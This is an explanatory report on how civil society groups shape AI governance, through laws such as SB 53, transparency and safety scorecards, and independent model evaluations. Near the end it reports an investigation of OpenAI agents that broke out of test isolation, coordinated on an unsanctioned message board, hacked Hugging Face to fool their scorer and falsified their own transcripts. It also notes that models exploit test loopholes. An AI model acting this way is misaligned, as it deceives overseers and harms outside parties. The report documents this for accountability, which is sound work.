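# Civil Society Organisations in AI Governance: Monitoring, Transparency Demands and Arms-Control Dialogue

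## What civil society organisations are and how they can affect AI governance

Civil society organisations are groups outside government and business that act on public questions. AI governance is the mix of laws, technical standards and company rules that steers how people build and use artificial intelligence. In this field, civil society organisations grade companies on their safety practices, test AI products, bring lawsuits, lobby for laws and host talks on military AI between experts from rival states. *AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, traces the interest in governing AI worldwide to the success of machine learning in the late 2010s and the rapid spread of generative AI that followed.

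None of these organisations can compel a company or a government to do anything. They have to change the decisions of people who hold power, such as regulators, judges, chief executives and voters, which makes it hard to know what effect their work has.

### Who counts

UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, uses a definition from a 2004 UN report that excludes profit-making and governing but includes trade unions, professional associations and universities. ESCWA, the UN's commission for Western Asia, notes in its glossary entry *Civil society organizations* that some definitions also include certain businesses, such as the media and private schools. The narrower definition makes more sense for AI because many of these groups monitor businesses.

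Five kinds of organisation do most of the work:

- Membership and advocacy groups press for particular outcomes. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers.
- Watchdogs check whether companies or governments do what they promised or what the law requires. AI Forensics, a European group, runs technical investigations of influential algorithms whose workings are not public.
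- University centres do research and train people. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, at the University of Oxford, studies how governments could manage the risks of advanced AI.
- Think tanks turn research into advice for governments. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in Washington, published a long guide to implementing California's AI safety law.
- Non-profit evaluators test AI systems or review a developer's evidence, often with access that the developer grants. METR, in California, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can finish on their own.

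The categories overlap. Jones (2022), in *Towards Civil Strategization of AI in Germany*, observes that organisations usually play several of these roles and that the roles shift over time. People from a university, a think tank and a non-profit evaluator wrote the Carnegie guide.

Some bodies are borderline cases. The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law, but states gave it its mandate through the Geneva Conventions, and diplomats treat it as something close to an international organisation. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research does the work of a think tank, and its reports read much like Carnegie's, but it falls outside the definition because it is part of the UN. Companies also fund institutes of their own, such as the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on safety practices. It answers to the frontier developers that fund it,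 the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models and that other groups are trying to check. The OpenAI Foundation is more unusual still, because it is a non-profit that controls one of those companies.

### The legal background

Much of the scrutiny starts from two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published plan, which states the dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set danger level. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Leading developers wrote both voluntarily before California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, required this kind of disclosure.

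SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, fine-tuning included. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days;
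- publish with each new model a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part (a system card will do);
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses internally.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on critical safety incidents and report dangers or violations. A large developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

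California's SB 53 sets a high bar for reportable incidents. A critical safety incident must involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, unless a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single event. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said that this did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

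The EU's AI Act applies to a wider set of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* lists four basic duties that providers of these models have had since August 2025: keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

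California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act give advocacy groups little formal role, so these groups have to rely mainly on persuasion. Under SB 53, any member of the public can report an incident, but the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review reports from developers. The AI Act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model a right to complain about its provider, and lets a panel of independent scientists alert the European Commission to a risk.

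### From an action to a changed decision

Timing affects how well all of the levers work. Renaissance Numérique divides a public decision into five stages: setting the agenda, drafting, validation (usually a vote), implementation and review. Outside groups have the least room to act when votes take place and the most at the beginning, when they can mobilise the press and the public, and at the end, when they can report on what went wrong.

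Civil society organisations most often influence AI governance by publishing information. In November 2023, AI Forensics and Amnesty International published an investigation of how TikTok's recommendations might affect teenagers' health. The press covered it, and in February 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok, though it might have done so without the investigation. For publication to work, a group has to get the facts, publish them, reach an official with the power to act, and give that official a reason to use them. Groups often fail at the first step because outsiders cannot get the facts. SB 53, for example, exempts incident reports from California's public records law and lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Even when the facts are public, officials may not act on them. Everyone knew about the Hugging Face hack, but SB 53 did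 not cover it.

A group can also try to damage a company's reputation with criticism, or improve it with praise. To change the company's behaviour, what the group publishes has to reach people the company needs, such as customers, investors or the engineers it wants to hire. Those people must be willing to take their money or labour elsewhere, or the company must at least fear that they will. The company must also expect the bad press to hurt it more than changing course would. This can fail if customers don't notice or have no better product to switch to. A company may also rewrite the document that earned it a bad grade without changing its practice. SB 53 makes this riskier for large developers, because breaking their own published frameworks is now a violation.

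Civil society groups can use lawsuits to seek court orders that companies must obey. A group first needs the right to sue, then evidence, a ruling or settlement, and a defendant that complies. The American Civil Liberties Union and several other groups met the first requirement in 2020, when they sued Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, under an Illinois privacy law on behalf of their members and clients. Groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, because only California's Attorney General can. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a review by the law firm WilmerHale, found the same restriction in the state's newest technology laws, except for one on companion chatbots that lets harmed children and their parents sue. A group with evidence against a frontier developer may therefore do best to give it to the Attorney General, who has more legal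 options. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in November 2026, and the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance.

Civil society organisations can also influence AI governance more quietly, by supplying expertise. Few of the officials who have to write AI rules know the technology well, so a group that offers usable text can shape the result. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means proposing it and working for its passage. A bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025) names three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of SB 53. Outside experts can also give advice after a law passes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written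 for Carnegie, advises the state on which companies SB 53 should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Experts also take their knowledge to new jobs in government and industry. One of the paper's co-authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another at Anthropic, a frontier developer.

Advice can just as easily have no visible effect. Jones studied how Germany wrote its 2018 national AI strategy and its 2020 update. For the update, ministries convened seven expert groups with 110 participants, and more civil society organisations took part than in the first round. One participant described a fixed agenda with little room for real discussion. The ministries then circulated the minutes and negotiated the text privately among themselves. Jones compared the published strategy with what the groups had asked for and interviewed three of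 their representatives, but neither Jones nor the participants could tell whether the advice had made a difference. One interviewee thought that civil society's concerns had ended up mainly in the headlines.

Convening works best for people who cannot easily meet in an official capacity. In a track 2 dialogue, experts from rival states, some of whom advise their governments, hold unofficial talks. For the talks to affect policy, a host must bring the experts together, they must find a proposal both sides could accept and take it home, and an official must adopt it. Any of these steps can fail. The last is the most likely to, because by then the experts may have lost influence with their governments or relations between the states may have worsened. Even a proposal that most governments like can fail in a formal forum that works by consensus, such as the talks on autonomous weapons under the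 UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

Civil society groups can also influence representatives through voters. A group persuades its members or the wider public, they tell their representatives, and the representatives come to believe they will lose seats if they vote the wrong way. Unions are well placed to do this because they have many members whom politicians expect to vote. SB 947 passed over the opposition of the state's chamber of commerce, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, the last day he could. Outsiders cannot tell whether he was thinking of votes or found the arguments convincing. On most AI questions, this kind of pressure is weak because people hold an opinion but vote on other issues. Winning over a legislature may also not be enough. Newsom, for example, vetoed SB 1047, the broader bill that preceded SB 53.

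Companies can influence governments in a way that non-profits cannot, because governments consider where businesses might invest even when nobody lobbies them. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, calls this structural power.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Suppose a parliament passes a law giving hospitals 20 days to report serious errors by diagnostic AI systems. A patients' association had asked for 10 days and the hospitals' federation for 60. The association announces a victory, but it is unclear whether its request influenced the law.

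One way to approach this is preference attainment, which estimates influence by comparing what a group asked for with the final text. The law is 10 days away from the association's wish and 40 days away from the federation's, so the association looks like the winner. But perhaps the ministry's first draft, written before anyone lobbied, already had 20 days in it. To allow for that, a researcher can measure how far the text moved:

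influence = |group's wish − first draft| − |group's wish − final law|

If the figure in the first draft was 45 days, the association scores |10 − 45| − |10 − 20| = 25, and the federation scores −25. If it was 20, both score zero. Dür describes a study that applied this kind of calculation to national positions on 15 European Commission proposals.

The choice of starting point affects how successful a group appears. Without any law, the hospitals would not have to report errors at all, so compared with that, even a first draft of 20 days is a large gain for patients. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that groups' measured success depends on whether researchers take the no-law outcome into account.

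Preference attainment works even when the lobbying was secret, and researchers can apply it to hundreds of decisions. But a score of 25 only shows that the text moved towards the association. The minister might have changed it because a newspaper exposed a fatal misdiagnosis between the two drafts. Big organisations may get what they want without trying. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that larger organisations reported more success even when they lobbied little. The method can also miss influence, because a federation that fails to get its 60 days may have stopped a 5-day rule.

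In process tracing, the researcher follows documents and testimony step by step, from what the group wanted, through its letters and meetings, to the officials' response and the final text, checking rival explanations along the way. If a ministry memo proposing 20 days predates the association's first letter, the association's claim to have won that figure is doubtful. The claim is much more plausible if the figure first appears in a draft two days after the association met the minister, and stronger still if an official confirms it.

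Legislative records occasionally show why a bill changed. In its analysis of SB 53, a California Assembly committee wrote that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. This is good evidence that the bill's opponents influenced it.

The evidence linking advice to a policy text usually has gaps. When ministries negotiate in private, as in Germany, a researcher may find no link and wrongly conclude that none existed. Interviews are of limited help because lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence and officials have reason to deny it. Asking people who is powerful has the same problem. Dür reports that non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists working on European trade policy complain about each other's influence. Process tracing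 also takes so much work that researchers can study only a few cases, often the most heated ones, which may not resemble the rest.

Dür judges that process tracing tends to understate influence and that preference attainment tends to overstate it, so a study that uses both should be more accurate. He leaves open what to conclude when the two methods disagree.

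## Scorecards of AI companies' published practices

An outside group makes a scorecard by asking the same questions about every company and publishing the answers side by side. Each question, called an indicator, has a fixed definition and a scoring rule. The group works mainly from documents, so it doesn't need access to the companies' models.

Two scorecards of AI developers have each had several editions, so readers can track the same companies over time. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade how well companies manage the dangers of their models.

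### How researchers score transparency

Foundation models are much the same as the general-purpose models that the EU's AI Act covers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how they made the third edition, which came out in December 2025:

1. They wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.
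2. They asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports on six others that they considered too important to leave out, using public documents and an AI agent that helped with the search.
3. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.
4. Each company saw its draft scores and could dispute them or disclose more. This raised the average score by 9.71 points.
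5. The final score is the number of indicators that a company satisfied.

Every point counts the same, so a company earns as much for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies did, as for disclosing how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, which none did. Disclosing the overlap would tell outsiders far more, because a model that has already seen the test questions will score too well. A company can also earn a point without giving the information requested. For example, if it rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it gets the point for saying so and naming the firm that does know.

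The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score any company has received, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last at 14. Wan and colleagues published their paper on the 2025 edition in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December of that year.

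Companies are most secretive about training data. On average they satisfied 15 percent of the indicators on its size, make-up and availability, and 26 percent of those on computing power. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model was released. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good test results attract customers, whereas evidence of risk could help people who sue the companies.

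Google also told the researchers that figures on computing power, combined with other technical details, could help competitors copy its methods and attackers find weaknesses. Anthropic called the information for 27 of the 100 indicators proprietary. Wan and colleagues reply that disclosure is largely a choice, since IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on what goes into a model. IBM's example is only partly convincing, because IBM sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and it put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million. A company that spends far more on a model has more to lose by explaining how it was made. The security argument is weaker than the commercial one, since Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to score on that indicator.

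### Whether companies became more secretive in 2025

The researchers changed both the questions and the companies, so the drop from 58 to 41 doesn't necessarily mean that the whole industry became less open. They wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, adapted 36 and kept nine unchanged. Many indicators became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. The four companies new to the index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from 55 to 49.

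Of those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Amazon lost 2, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Amazon's loss is too small to mean much, because stricter questions could easily account for it. They are less likely to explain Meta's loss, because IBM and Amazon faced the same new questions, and Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4, although it had released one for Llama 2. Mistral's drop has several causes, including that the researchers had to write its report in 2025 and that its flagship was no longer an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run.

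Scores also depend on who writes the report. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54, against 25 for the other six. Part of this gap is artificial, because a company can include facts that no outsider could have found. Wan and colleagues therefore looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released code or a log of changes to the model, where it should hardly matter who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own still did better, satisfying 4.6 of the six on average against 3.5. They probably are more open, but the total scores exaggerate the difference.

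*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), a later audit, avoids the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 indicators from 2025 to old and new models. All 24 concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The audit compared each release with the one before it in ten model families. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Developers lost 38 points and gained 28 in total, a net loss of less than half a point per release. This points to a slow decline in openness, much milder than the headline averages suggest.

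Islam and Zaman also found that a steady or rising total score can hide declines in what a company discloses. Llama 3.1 scored two points higher than Llama 2, even though Meta no longer gave an adequate breakdown of the languages in its training data. The audit covers only models whose weights are available, which leaves out Anthropic's Claude and most other leading models. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, and Islam and Zaman then checked every score. Because neither scored the models from scratch, they could not measure how often they would have agreed.

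### How experts grade safety

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gather the evidence and outside experts grade it. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, came out in July. It covers nine companies, which the institute chose mainly for the quality of their models, while making sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains:

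- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- Current Harms (9) covers results on safety tests, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the quality of the published plans.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
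- Information Sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

The institute's staff collected company documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven reviewers then read the evidence, and each graded every company from A+ to F in the domains they knew best, using an absolute standard rather than comparing the companies with one another. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

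Readers who try to reproduce an overall score from the published letters will get a slightly different number. Anthropic's letters, in the order above, are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. On the institute's scale, that gives:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

Anthropic's published overall score is 2.66, which is higher than the average of its letter grades because each letter marks the bottom of a range. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just below 2.7, so a domain score of 2.5 appears as a C+ but counts as 2.5 in the overall average. Anthropic's domain scores were about 0.11 higher on average than the values of its letter grades.

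The table sets the safety results beside the transparency scores. Google's transparency score covers the whole company.

| Company | Safety, Summer 2026 | Safety, Winter 2025 | Transparency, 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | 46 | −5 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 35 | −14 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 41 | −6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | 31 | −29 |
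| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | not scored | – |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | D- | 26 | new |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 14 | new |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | 32 | new |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | 18 | −37 |

Small differences in the safety scores mean little. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba although its letter grades are slightly worse. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and its grade is listed as a C+ in the institute's text but a C in the table. A single reviewer could have lifted OpenAI back to a C+ by raising one grade from, say, a C to a B, even if all seven reviewers graded every domain. The larger gaps are more informative. Three companies score 2 or more, Meta scores 1.32, and the other five score below 0.9.

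### What the reviewers found

The reviewers' most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Anthropic replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has backed away from its own.

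In response to the argument that a company pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, the reviewers say that standards will fall everywhere if every company makes its safeguards depend on the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have said they would support a slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The companies have not defined what would trigger or end such a pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, says in a statement published by the institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

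The finding about pledges is more reliable than the grades because outsiders can compare the old and new versions of a published framework. SB 53 may also have made firm pledges less attractive. It penalises companies for breaking their published frameworks, so an unconditional promise to pause is riskier than a conditional one. There is no direct evidence that this risk influenced any of the four companies.

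Existential Safety had the lowest grades. Anthropic and OpenAI led with a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. The reviewers gave the top three some credit for their research but found that none had a credible plan for controlling far more capable systems. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because finding a problem doesn't prevent it.

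The reviewers assessed companies' conduct as well as their promises. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the company had enforced an agreement barring someone from criticising it. OpenAI had strong outside testing, but it told the institute that some of that testing finished only after many of its staff had been using the model. The timing matters because a model can cause harm inside a company before its release.

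### How far to trust the safety grades

The evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves. The institute says it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't publish its practices. This makes the low grades harder to interpret than the high ones. On governance, for example, some reviewers found little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

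The problem is worst for Chinese companies, which are subject to binding rules and government standards and publish fewer voluntary commitments. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help them account for this. It still advised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish full safety frameworks, and criticised deference to the government as a strategy for extreme risks.

The grades also depend heavily on judgment. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, so two of them could agree on the facts and still give different grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how much reviewers disagree or check for bias. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, which OpenAI opposed. One of the indicators covers companies' positions on AI safety laws. The institute says it chose reviewers without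 conflicts of interest, but outsiders cannot tell whether Revanur graded the domain that includes this indicator.

Two Information Sharing indicators are questionable. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, a public appeal to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company can run a careful safety programme and still disagree with that appeal. The effect on the scores is probably small. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, going from nothing to full marks on both would add at most 0.14 to the overall score, which could move a company past a close rival but would not close the 0.38 gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

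Answering the survey may help a company's ranking in other ways too. The five companies that answered are the top five in the ranking. For the first time, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. But companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, and the reviewers had other reasons to mark xAI down, including reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children.

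The institute has a reasonable case for its design. The survey brings out important facts that are not public, such as the details of their whistleblowing policies that Meta and Google DeepMind shared. With fixed weights, a company that published many minor documents could outscore one that had solved a serious problem. Experts can look at the whole record and decide what matters most. The institute admits that this freedom makes the grading less consistent. To make editions easier to compare, it kept 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous one.

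Another way to test the grades is to compare them with other ratings. Eight companies appear in both indexes, and the two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. The main exception is DeepSeek, which ranks fourth on transparency but seventh on safety, because it discloses a good deal about how it built its model but has no published safety framework. The agreement is only weak support for the safety grades, since companies score higher on both indexes for publishing more.

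SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute's reviewers assigned their own Safety Frameworks grades but used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so SaferAI's ratings are not an independent check on those grades. The institute also drew on AI Lab Watch, a website where Zach Stein-Perlman tracked companies' safety research. He last updated it in September 2025, so the institute's staff had to add newer work.

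### Whether scores change what companies do

The clearest effect came in 2024, when the transparency researchers first asked companies to submit reports. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company scored the year before disclosed something new. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their flagship models. The companies published this information in reports they wrote for the index, so it is hard to attribute the disclosures to anything else. Some disclosures were easy to make, however, such as statements that a company had not used human workers to create training data.

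Some companies became less open between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and estimated the energy used. It disclosed neither figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used but no longer the number. The companies did not provide the same facts about their newer models, though they may have left the older information available.

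Companies also became less willing to take part. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), shows that 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 percent in 2025. One company that declined said it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined and received no score. A company can therefore avoid a bad score by declining, unless the researchers score it anyway, as they did with Anthropic and Mistral.

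The transparency index may have a more lasting effect through legislation. Wan and colleagues say that policymakers drew on the 2023 edition for the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress, though this is the researchers' own account of their influence. They also expect the Act's requirement to publish a summary of training data to raise scores in the next edition.

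The AI Safety Index has no comparable record of changes that companies made in response to it. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but it published the framework as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached and after a change in its leadership. The institute praised Google DeepMind for adding manipulation by AI to its safety framework, but Wan and colleagues had already linked that addition to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation as a major risk. The four companies that weakened their pause pledges did so while the institute was regularly grading them.

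Ranking companies may limit the pressure on them. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP story in Digital Journal, reported that Anthropic had the highest score and that the industry as a whole was failing. Anthropic could thus get favourable publicity from a C+. Wan and colleagues suspect something similar in their transparency index, where the five Frontier Model Forum members all scored between 31 and 46. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

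The institute also advises each company on how to improve its grade. It recommends that Mistral and DeepSeek first publish a safety framework, which they could do without changing much else. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, which would change who makes the decisions. If companies follow only the easier advice, their grades could improve faster than their safety.

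## Independent tests and investigations of AI systems

Scorecards that grade companies rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish. Testers and investigators examine the AI system itself, or internal records that the public never sees, so they can find problems that a company has missed or kept quiet. For example, even if a toy maker has an excellent child-safety policy, a tester can ask its AI toy where to find matches and see how it responds.

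### What outsiders can learn at each level of access

Anyone can test a public product. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done for METR of how well public models perform on tasks relevant to AI research. The developer can't block such results, and other people can repeat the tests. But testers see only what a model does in the situations they thought to try, and they learn nothing about models the company hasn't released.

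Some developers let evaluators test a model before its release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 and let it see the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR relied mainly on this information and ran only a few tests of its own. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR again had ten business days and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research (METR, 2026). It did not try to verify that Anthropic was complying with its own safety policy. Anthropic could edit the summaries of both evaluations before METR signed off on them. Early testing can reveal problems before customers are exposed to them, but evaluators with so little time depend heavily on what the developer tells them.

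Outsiders can use a company's internal records to compare its claims with the evidence behind them, but how much they learn depends on which records the company shares. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report they were reviewing, so they could assess its reasoning but not independently check its facts. Evaluators who can also interview staff and request more data can do much more, as METR did twice in 2026.

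Another weakness of testing is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A dangerous model could therefore pass, and better access only partly fixes this problem.

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit known software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many of them made contact and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then brought in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

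Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

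The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and tried to falsify their own records. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, all small-scale. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

Nobody could have learned this by testing OpenAI's products, because the evidence about motives comes from the agents' written reasoning and most of the activity came from an internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. People had also underestimated the scale of the attack, thinking that only one or two agents attacked the company directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

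The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The first lasted two days, and they returned partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. They ended up with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. At least one of the AI analyses failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The researchers couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

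OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The researchers could not investigate the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in that last week and why, but it is much less useful for deciding whether OpenAI was careless, as California alleges in its lawsuit.

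OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the researchers' private report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

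### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR had more time at Anthropic, where it studied whether AI is speeding up AI development. If each model helps build the next, dangerous abilities could arrive before companies or governments are ready for them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

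Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

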